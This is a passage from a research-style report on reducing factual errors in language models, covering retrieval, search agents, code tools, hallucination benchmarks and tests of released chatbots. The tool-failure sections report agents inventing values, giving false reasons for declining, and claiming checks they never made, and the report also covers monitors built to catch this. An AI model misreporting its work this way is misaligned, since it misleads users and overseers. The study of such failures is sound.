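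The direct evidence comes from mathematics problems, simulations and a task with digits. The rubric experiments are closer to everyday use, but their final judges were language models, and the rubrics covered more than factual accuracy.

Random mistakes could cancel out less in factual training than in mathematics training. Correct answers to many mathematics problems push the model in a shared direction, which outweighs scattered mistakes, but arbitrary facts have little in common. Admitting ignorance is a habit that applies across questions, so random mistakes should harm training in caution less than training in particular facts.

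A factual checker's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. They tend to involve obscure subjects, recent changes and claims that no page states outright, so a model trained on the checker's verdicts may learn to leave out true but little-known facts. Moya and colleagues do not cover this case, because they assume that the checker never rejects a right answer. Something similar happened in the TruthRL experiment, where a simple rule-based grader led the model to abstain almost every time. A checker can also push a model towards true but irrelevant statements, as happened when models were rewarded for precision alone.

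Audits that compare how a checker scores confident and cautious answers, or answers about famous and obscure subjects, are more useful for training than a measure of its overall accuracy. People need to repeat these audits as training changes the model's answers, but they can check a sample of the latest answers instead of labelling all of them.

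## Experiments with search, code and other tools

Search can supply the obscure and recent facts that models and checkers most often get wrong, and a program can do calculations.

### How retrieval works

Patrick Lewis and colleagues set out what became the standard design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). When a user asks where the soil chemist earned her doctorate, the system works as follows:

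1. **Index.** In advance, software splits the documents into short passages (21 million of them for Wikipedia). A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists.
2. **Query.** A second network turns the question into a list of the same length.
3. **Ranking.** The software multiplies the question's list by each passage's list, number by number, and adds up the products. It picks the passages with the highest totals.
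4. **Insertion.** It places those passages in the model's input, next to the question.
5. **Answer.** The model writes an answer using both.

The model in the 2020 paper read each passage separately and then combined the results:

P(answer) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the chemist's staff page gets a weight of 0.7 and a page about a namesake gets 0.3. If the model gives "Wageningen" a probability of 0.9 with the first page as input and 0.1 with the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Most current systems instead put all the passages into the input together. Either way, a passage ranks highly because it resembles the question, whether or not it is true.

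Lewis and colleagues updated their system by swapping its index. They asked it who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system named the right person about 70% of the time with the index from the right year, and at most 12% of the time with the index from the other year. Swapping the index requires no retraining and avoids the damage that thousands of direct edits do to a model.

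Giving a model documents does not always reduce its errors by much. Before Wei and colleagues trained their Llama model to abstain, it answered more CRAG questions correctly with documents than without them, but it gave almost as many wrong answers because it abstained half as often.

### Learning when and what to search

Answering a question often takes more than one search. The chemist's staff page might give only the title of her thesis, and a second search for that title could find the university's record. Some earlier systems, such as WebGPT, learned to search from demonstrations, but *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good demonstrations are hard to collect at scale.

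*Search-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model can write a search query between two special markers while it reasons. Software runs the search and inserts the results, and the model then continues reasoning, searches again or answers. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method, and neither method needs examples of good reasoning steps.

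Suppose the model makes four attempts at the question about the chemist, and only one ends with the right university. If that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including its queries, so nobody has to label which queries were good. Search-R1 leaves the retrieved text out of the update because the model did not write it.

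Two models trained this way beat ordinary retrieval systems by an average of 41% and 20% in relative terms, where a rise from 30% to 42% correct answers would count as 40%. The systems compared used the same base models, training data and retrieval software, so the gains can't come from a better search engine.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that finds nothing in its search but guesses the right university receives the same full reward as one that researched the answer well. Like any reward for accuracy alone, this encourages guessing. *To Answer or to Abstain*, a 2026 successor, therefore lets the agent finish with a reply such as "not enough information".

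An agent that refuses to answer gets a reward of 1 − p − penalty, where p is the estimated chance of success. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answering earns p on average, so refusing is better only when p is below (1 − penalty)/2. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, the agent should refuse when its chance of being right is under 40%.

### Running code instead of guessing digits

Without tools, a language model produces the result of a calculation piece by piece, as it produces any other text. Suppose a field holds 84 tonnes of carbon per hectare and loses 0.7% of the remaining carbon each year. A tempting shortcut for 30 years is to subtract 30 × 0.7%, or 21%, which leaves 66.4 tonnes. A model with a code tool can write

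84 * 0.993 ** 30

where ** means "to the power of". The computer returns 68.04.

If the model had written the shortcut as code, the computer would still have calculated the wrong figure. Code prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct a badly framed problem or a wrong loss rate. It also helps with tasks that are awkward for language models but trivial for a program, such as counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

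### HalluHard: the same models with and without search

Short questions have become too easy for testing search. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and about 3% of the questions are faulty. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark built from conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model acting as the user writes two follow-up questions per conversation. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims, except on the programming questions.

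An automatic judge extracts claims along with their citations, then searches the web for up to five rounds. It opens web pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant text, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, a model with web search reads the whole answer and looks for packages, imports or functions that do not exist.

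To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and judged up to five claims per answer. They ran all 200 programming conversations. The rates for programming are shares of answers, and those for the other subjects are shares of claims.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
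| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models on average, but each did slightly worse in one subject, which could easily be due to chance. Opus made errors in 174 of 600 programming answers with search, compared with 154 without, and 13 of the 20 extra cases involved Elixir, a less common programming language. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases rose by 2.1 points with search, which is smaller than the differences between its reasoning settings. Without search, its error rate on these cases was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

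Fan and colleagues tested only these two models with search, because the judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open models' services had no built-in search. The two models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The rates also overstate how often the models said something false, because a true statement with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and under the instructions for legal cases, a citation fails if a single detail, such as the year, is wrong. Without search, the models had to cite from memory, which is unusually hard.

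The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims from research answers, it matched the agreed labels of two postgraduates 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed as cited and 87.9% of the time on whether that source supported the claim. The checker SAFE, which uses only search extracts, scored 94.0% and 81.8% on the same two questions. The two postgraduates agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

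### What goes wrong when a model can search

Errors in a system with search have several possible causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | In the chemist's biography |
|---|---|
| No search made | The model names her university from memory |
| Nothing found | No page gives her university, but the model names one anyway |
| False source found | A page confuses her with a namesake, and the model repeats the mistake |
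| Good source misread | A page says she taught at Wageningen, and the model writes that she studied there |
| Citation does not support the claim | The model cites her staff page, which does not mention her doctorate |

The last two causes account for most of the remaining errors on HalluHard's research questions. Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the content was unsupported. Subtracting the wrong references from all hallucinations gives the share of claims with a correct reference but unsupported content.

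| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference, claim not supported | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong references. It hardly changed GPT-5.2's share of claims in the third column, partly because many more of its references were now correct. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

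Some of the remaining errors occurred because the models could not directly open PDF files, the format of many research papers. A model might find the right paper but see only its summary. Opus cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this explains why their results differed. If so, Opus did better partly because it chose sources that were easier to read.

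HalluHard does not distinguish a misread source from a citation added to a claim the model already had in memory. In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. The model may have misread the paper or never read that part. A model that misreads sources needs better access to the text or better reading, while one that adds citations to remembered claims has to learn to check them.

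A model can also read a source correctly and still be wrong because the source is false, as in GopherCite's answer about Red Bull. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which altered documents overrode a model's correct knowledge, and others in which poor retrieval made a model's answers worse than those it gave from memory.

The decision not to search is harder to study, but a separate test with 350 short questions provides indirect evidence. Some questions were about obscure things that exist, such as the dimensions of a painting by a lesser-known artist, and others were about invented ones. Models more often declined to answer questions about invented works and papers, and guessed when the subject was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects appear in the training data enough to make models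 likely to guess. If so, a model that searches only when it is unsure might not search on the subjects where it most needs to.

A model can also repeat an earlier mistake instead of running a new search. On research questions without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave 152 wrong references in its first answers and repeated 19 of them later in the same conversations. Error rates rose from turn to turn in every subject except programming, where follow-up questions tended to narrow the task.

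Programming errors are easier to catch by running the code than by searching. One of HalluHard's examples of an invented import is a function called "dataframe" from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. A search reveals the mistake only if it finds the right page of documentation, whereas running the line produces an error message at once.

### When the tool itself fails

A failed search may return an error, an empty page or a plausible but incomplete result. The most detailed experiments on such failures use files, databases and internal company systems rather than web search, but in both settings the model can either report the failure or make something up.

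Sethi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only by using a tool to look up a record, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. Every lookup failed. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the lookup result did not support or gave a false reason for declining, such as a privacy policy that did not exist. The main analysis covered 688 questions and used a prompt instructing the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

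| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A result without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| The word "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

All the results below the first row came with the status "ok". The model reported a failure when the tool's output stated it, but often missed failures it had to infer. The highest rates may exaggerate the harm, because they include answers that give "[REDACTED]" or a string of symbols as the account balance, which few users would believe.

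Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 (14.1%) to 6 (0.87%). Since every lookup in the benchmark fails, a model that always reported failure would also do well on it, so the instruction still needs testing with tools that work.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026) used longer tasks in which the agent could often find another way to the answer. They ran four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made selected tool calls fail. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time, failed honestly 37.1% of the time and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer 17.3% of the time.

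Agents invented or misreported results most often when a tool returned incomplete data. They did so in 38.3% of these runs, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system denied them permission to read a file. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The best of the four models, DeepSeek-V4, had an overall rate of 5.5%, but a rate of 27.2% with incomplete data.

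Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. It mainly uses ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer appear in the tools' output and to recalculate sums and averages. An earlier version had asked a language model whether the answer was invented, and it rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46). With the new monitor, right answers rose to 56.3% and false ones fell to 10.8%. A stronger language model also monitored the agent's steps, so the code checks may not account for all of the improvement. The code checks would also miss the revenue error, because the rows the agent had received do add up to $32,000.

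An explicit error message makes an honest report more likely but doesn't guarantee one. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) studies claims such as "I verified the page" made after the browser has timed out, and finds far fewer of them when the model must report its evidence in a structured form. The zero rate that Sethi and colleagues found for announced errors comes from one model and single lookups.

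The effect of reasoning is less clear. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents made up results 8.3 percentage points more often when they could not reason step by step before acting. But in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which reports 1,920 trials, reasoning models noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same family and took more actions with no net gain in recovery. These results could both be right, because the first experiment removed written reasoning from the same agents, while the second compared models with different training.

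### Do errors without search still matter?

Many tests measure factual errors with search switched off. One objection is that the results describe a product nobody uses, since developers train their models to search and users have the tool available. The near-perfect SimpleQA scores support this objection for short questions with a clear answer on the web. On such questions, a model's error rate from memory is a poor predictor of the error rate a user with search will see.

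The opposing argument is that searching for every statement costs too much. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, the hallucination rate of GPT-5 models can be as low as about 1% even without browsing. At that rate, about 99 searches in 100 would only confirm what the model had written. The search queries that HalluHard's judge used to check about 120 claims cost only 11 cents, and the rest of the bill came from having a model read the results. That expense may be acceptable for a legal memo but is hard to justify for every casual question.

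A model therefore has to use the knowledge it already has to choose when to search, write queries and judge which results to believe. This seems a good reason to keep testing models without search, especially on whether they recognize what they don't know. But someone choosing between two products that both search should give more weight to tests with search on. In HalluHard's research results, GPT-5.2 and Opus had similar hallucination rates without search (75.3% and 84.0%), but with search GPT-5.2's was far higher (52.6% against 29.6%).

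### The work that people still do

Someone has to decide what goes into an index, how to divide the documents and when to replace old ones. A company that searches its own files makes these decisions itself, and makers of legal research products choose which cases and commentaries to include. Developers of a system that searches the open web leave most of the selection to a search engine's ranking, but they can still block or prefer particular sites.

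Tools also need written descriptions, which typically give the tool's name, its purpose and the information it requires. The model relies on these descriptions to decide when to use a tool. In the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, 336 of the 1,024 questions fell outside the tool's stated purpose. The researchers also examined nine widely available frameworks for building agents and found that none of the standard prompts included instructions for handling a tool failure. The sentence that reduced dishonest answers took little effort to write, and it also worked unchanged in three of those frameworks.

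Training a search agent requires questions with reference answers, and checking its work requires expert time. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to label HalluHard's roughly 120 research claims because they first had to understand the papers.

This still takes much less work per fact than writing rules or labelling answers. To get reliable answers about drug interactions, a hospital would need pharmacists to choose the reference works and decide which one to follow when two disagree, but they would not have to enter each interaction by hand. They would have to revisit those choices whenever a publisher withdrew or revised one of the works, because a search tool will keep returning the old edition until it is removed from the index.

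## Observations of released systems

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing in one model. The developers of a released product such as ChatGPT or Gemini choose its training data, post-training, search tool and hidden instructions together. To measure how often these products make factual errors, companies run benchmarks on them or replay real conversations, and journalists and fact-checkers ask the products about the news. Errors are also discovered when professionals rely on the answers, most visibly in court.

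### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The company Artificial Analysis runs its AA-Omniscience test without letting models search the web. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table uses version 1.1 results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

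| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

The shares of wrong answers and Opus's accuracy follow from the published rates. If Opus's accuracy is a, then a − 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.48, which gives 65%.

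Opus got more questions right than Carbon but was wrong more than three times as often. Of Google's two models, Carbon got ten more questions right per 100 than Argon and two or three more wrong. Carbon is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 80%.

Voss (2026), in the news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, probably confuses Carbon with Argon. The article cites the same benchmark, as updated on November 7, and calls Carbon's rate the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, a description that fits Argon. If 4.2% were Carbon's rate, the model would be wrong on fewer than 2% of all questions. The article also calls Carbon unreleased, although Google had opened it to the public three days earlier, on November 10, according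 to Franzen (2026) in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.

Scores also change when the benchmark does. Four weeks before the Carbon results, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the previous version of the test. On version 1.1, Google's newer model, Carbon, guessed more than Argon, although comparing Carbon's 11% with Argon's earlier 15% would suggest the opposite.

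In mid-2026, strong models differed widely in how often they guessed. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had recorded up to then, 57%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. GLM-5.2 was wrong on at most 28%, whatever its accuracy.

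According to the blog post, model size is the cause, and the largest models never learned to say "I don't know". Its own list supports this only weakly, because the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates, and Fable 5, which the post describes as one of the biggest models in the world, guessed about half as often as DeepSeek's.

Later results show that a model can become more accurate and guess less at the same time. In September, before the benchmark changed, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 51%, so it was wrong on about 19% of all questions. Compared with GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell by 18 points, right answers rose by 6, and abstentions and partly right answers together rose by 12. About two thirds of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from questions the model no longer tried to answer or answered only in part. The TruthRL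 experiment with documents produced nearly the same split.

Argon had a less favourable trade-off between hallucinations and accuracy. Artificial Analysis attributed much of its overall gain to fewer hallucinations, but found it 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model.

Rankings can differ again when models summarize documents. Voss cites a July 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara on which GPT 5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 3.3%. Such tests measure whether a summary is faithful to its source, which doesn't require the model to remember obscure facts.

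### Tests on ChatGPT traffic

Benchmark questions are harder and tidier than what most people ask a chatbot. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for the two main versions of GPT-5 and the models they replaced, in real use of ChatGPT with web search available.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
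| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model improved by saying less. From o3 to GPT-5 thinking, wrong claims per answer fell from about 1.1 to 0.3, while correct ones fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. GPT-5 main improved less on GPT-4o. Wrong claims fell from about 1.0 to 0.6 per answer, but correct ones also fell by almost one.

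Models trained for reasoning need not make more factual errors than other models, at least when search is available. In the table, the reasoning model o3 and the ordinary model GPT-4o had almost the same share of wrong claims, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did much better than the other version.

These rates depend heavily on how OpenAI runs the test. The news site Aigazine reports results from a later test, in which OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access grade the answers.

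| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In the later test, GPT-5 thinking's share of wrong claims is about a quarter of what it was in the earlier one, but its share of answers with a major error is higher. The prompts, the grading or the way of counting claims must have changed, so comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the earlier 4.5% would greatly overstate the progress. Within the later test, GPT-5.1 did worse than the model it replaced, so a newer release isn't always more accurate.

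OpenAI now also replays past conversations before it releases a model. It removes the last answer from each one, has the new model write another, and uses software to label the result. This compares the old and new models on the same users and questions, which is fairer than comparing error counts from two different months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often.

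The same replays were less encouraging about invented facts, which increased for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI plays down the increase because the overall rate is very low and the software that labels such cases is imprecise. It had already found an apparent increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. That is plausible, since a grader could mistake a correct name for an invented one if the original has been blanked out. Moreover, the replays test for deception and are not meant to count every factual error. When OpenAI compared simulated rates with actual rates for GPT-5.5, they typically differed by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than many of the changes OpenAI wants to detect.

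### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's recent safety reports concentrate on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. Error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them contain an error, and users report ten of those. The ordinary error rate is 5%, but a new model tested on the ten reported cases gets only questions that an earlier model got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against treating the results as error rates in actual use.

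Testing on flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. Some of the original errors happened by chance, so the old model might get those questions right on a second try, and a new model that is no better overall would get some of them right too. Users also report only the errors they notice, so a wrong university in the biography of a little-known soil chemist would probably never enter the test.

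| New model | Compared with | Results on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; answers with an error 3% less common |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; repeated the reported error significantly less often |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; repeated the reported error significantly less often |

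Peters reports the figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. The 50% in the title comes from a separate test on medical, legal and financial prompts, in which the number of false claims fell by 52.5%. This relative figure could describe a fall from 40% to 19% or from 2% to just under 1%, a difference that would matter to a patient.

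OpenAI attributes the apparent inconsistency between GPT-5.5's two results to the model making more claims per answer than GPT-5.4. For example, if GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of its answers would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 made 12 or 13 claims per answer, each with a 7.7% chance of being wrong, about 63% of its answers would still contain an error. The improvement therefore helps someone looking up a single date much more than someone who needs a whole answer to be correct.

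If a reported error was a guess, not repeating it is only a weak sign of accuracy, because a model can make a different wrong guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots about a dissertation, for example, they got three different wrong titles. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated reported errors much less often but made only slightly fewer errors in total, so new errors may have replaced many of the old ones. GPT-6 Astra improved clearly on both measures, especially at its fastest settings and with little reasoning.

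OpenAI has continued the test for its cheaper models. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality", and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes flagged conversations among that model's evaluations.

### Fact-checkers and journalists

Fact-checkers choose questions that the public needs answered correctly, whether or not chatbots tend to get them wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff assessed whether the answers were accurate, well sourced, up to date, consistent from day to day and balanced on civic questions.

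Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation when asked the sensitive civic questions. The recurring errors were subtler. Chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. An automatic checker could easily approve this second kind of error if it found a page about the place where the rule does apply.

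Full Fact asked each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which is a good way to measure consistency. A chatbot that answers a question correctly six days out of seven will usually pass a one-day test, even though one user in seven gets a wrong answer. However, the 1,540 answers from each chatbot cover at most 22 subjects, so they give a poor estimate of its overall error rate.

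In the largest news audit, conducted in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers. Another 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

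These figures seem to conflict with the NewsBench results, in which an automatic checker rejected at most 4.3% of chatbots' claims about politics. Part of the difference is that NewsBench reports errors per claim, while the journalists assessed whole answers. If an answer makes 15 claims and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, 37% of answers will contain an error. The journalists also counted missing or misleading sources, which can accompany a true statement. The two audits used models from different periods, so they are weak evidence of whether news answers have improved.

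NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has repeatedly run the same kind of test. Each time, it asks ten chatbots about ten false claims in circulation, raising each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone who wants to spread it.

| NewsGuard's test | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
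| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Over that year the chatbots stopped declining to answer. In slightly more than half of the cases where they would previously have declined, they now repeated the falsehood, and in the rest they corrected it. NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to sites that publish propaganda. The prompts are deliberately difficult, and a third of them imitate people with bad intentions, so the 35% rate of repeated falsehoods is far above what an ordinary user would encounter.

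### Legal research and invented court cases

Law is a demanding test of retrieval because lawyers need the right case and an accurate account of what it decided. In 2024, a team led by Stanford University researchers put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research products that search a publisher's own database. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

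Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17%, but it left more than 60% of the questions without a complete answer, so more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations. The study disproved marketing claims that retrieval had eliminated the problem. It could not measure how much retrieval had helped, because the products differed from GPT-4 in other ways besides document access. All of these systems have changed since the study.

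Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for briefs that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

The tracker counts cases, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the eightfold rise in a year doesn't measure a change in the models' accuracy. If four times as many lawyers used AI and courts became twice as likely to notice and record an invented citation, the count would rise eightfold with no change in the models. The total is also cumulative, so it can only grow.

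The cases also don't show which tool a lawyer used. A chatbot working from memory is very different from a legal database with retrieval, and a 2024 model is very different from a 2026 one. The count is most useful as evidence that people rely on unchecked answers even when a mistake can ruin their reputation.

Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to catch, because the other side searches for the case and finds nothing. An inaccurate summary of a real case takes much longer to expose. HalluHard suggests that, at least for research papers, giving a model search shifts its errors from inventing sources to misdescribing real ones. If the same happens in law, fewer invented cases could reach the courts while inaccurate summaries of real cases continue to go unnoticed.

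Factual errors now have consequences for companies as well as users. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained invented academic references. Voss also describes a May 2026 ruling in which a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. If other courts rule the same way, wrong answers will become more expensive for AI companies, which would weaken Xing's argument that commercial incentives favour confident answers.

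### Looking for the cause of an improvement

GPT-5 thinking made far fewer errors than o3, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which change was responsible. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behavior over its predecessor to improvements ranging from the choice of training text to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The published error rates don't show whether all the factual gains came from just one of these changes.

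Outsiders can measure the effect of search by switching it off. To measure the effect of each training stage, they would need the versions of the model saved after each one. These are available for OLMo 3, but the makers of the leading commercial models generally don't release them.

Released systems nevertheless show some of the patterns seen in laboratory experiments. Models that give fewer wrong answers often abstain more, as they did in the experiments that rewarded admitting ignorance. Instructions and training can also make models more honest about failed tools. When OpenAI gave its models a task that required search but made the search tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave the problem unmentioned, with both at their highest reasoning setting.

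Other observations of released systems fit the experiments less well. Amatya and colleagues found no substantial improvement when they retested five training methods on a small model, yet commercial models have improved a great deal. Larger models, bigger training budgets, better search or better training text could explain the difference. NewsGuard's results also conflict with the experiments in which retrieval supplied a missing fact. Those experiments mostly used Wikipedia or other collections chosen by the researchers, whereas a chatbot on the open web can find pages written to mislead it.

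## Cost and scaling of the four methods

Commercial models have improved more than the small models used in most experiments, possibly in part because their training budgets are larger. How much a training budget can achieve depends largely on the price of checking each additional fact.

### The price of one more fact

The time and money needed for human labelling vary with the difficulty of the claim. Researchers labelled part of *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set for detecting errors, at a rate of about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims from research reports, an average of about 25 minutes each. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues had three professional annotators judge each claim in chatbots' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media,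 at a cost of about $7.50 per claim.

Software is far cheaper than human raters for labelling easy claims. GPT models labelled all of *MUCH* for roughly $50, a job that would have taken people about 100 hours. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that raters on an earlier dataset earned $25 an hour. At that rate, the 100 hours would have cost $2,500.

According to its price list, *Flagship models*, OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of having the model read the results.

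| Method | Human work for a new subject | Cost of one more item | What extra compute buys | What fails first as it grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | An and colleagues: several hours to correct one refund policy | Lenat and Marcus: about 12 minutes per assertion, if Cyc has 20 million | Inference: faster checks of the same rules, but no new facts | Lenat and Marcus: coherence, because larger teams usually produced less in total |
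| Human labels | Inference: finding raters who know the subject and writing their instructions | Niwa and colleagues: $7.50 per claim | Ouyang and colleagues: a preference model that scores answers nobody has read | Huang and colleagues: expert time, at 25 minutes per claim |
| Automatic checkers | Fan and colleagues: 6,621 questions with reference answers, and 700 sentences checked by hand | *MUCH*: about 0.14 cents per claim | Plesner and colleagues: more graded answers, though a costlier checker may not train a better model | Wilson and colleagues: the reward, when the checker's mistakes favour one kind of answer |
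| Search and other tools | Inference: choosing sources and deciding which to follow when they disagree | OpenAI: 1 cent per search, plus reading | The HalluHard benchmark: far fewer wrong references | HalluHard: reading, because many correctly cited sources did not support the claim |

The costs in the third column are for different things. One Cyc assertion can cover every animal, while a label covers a single claim.

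### Checking 256,000 answers

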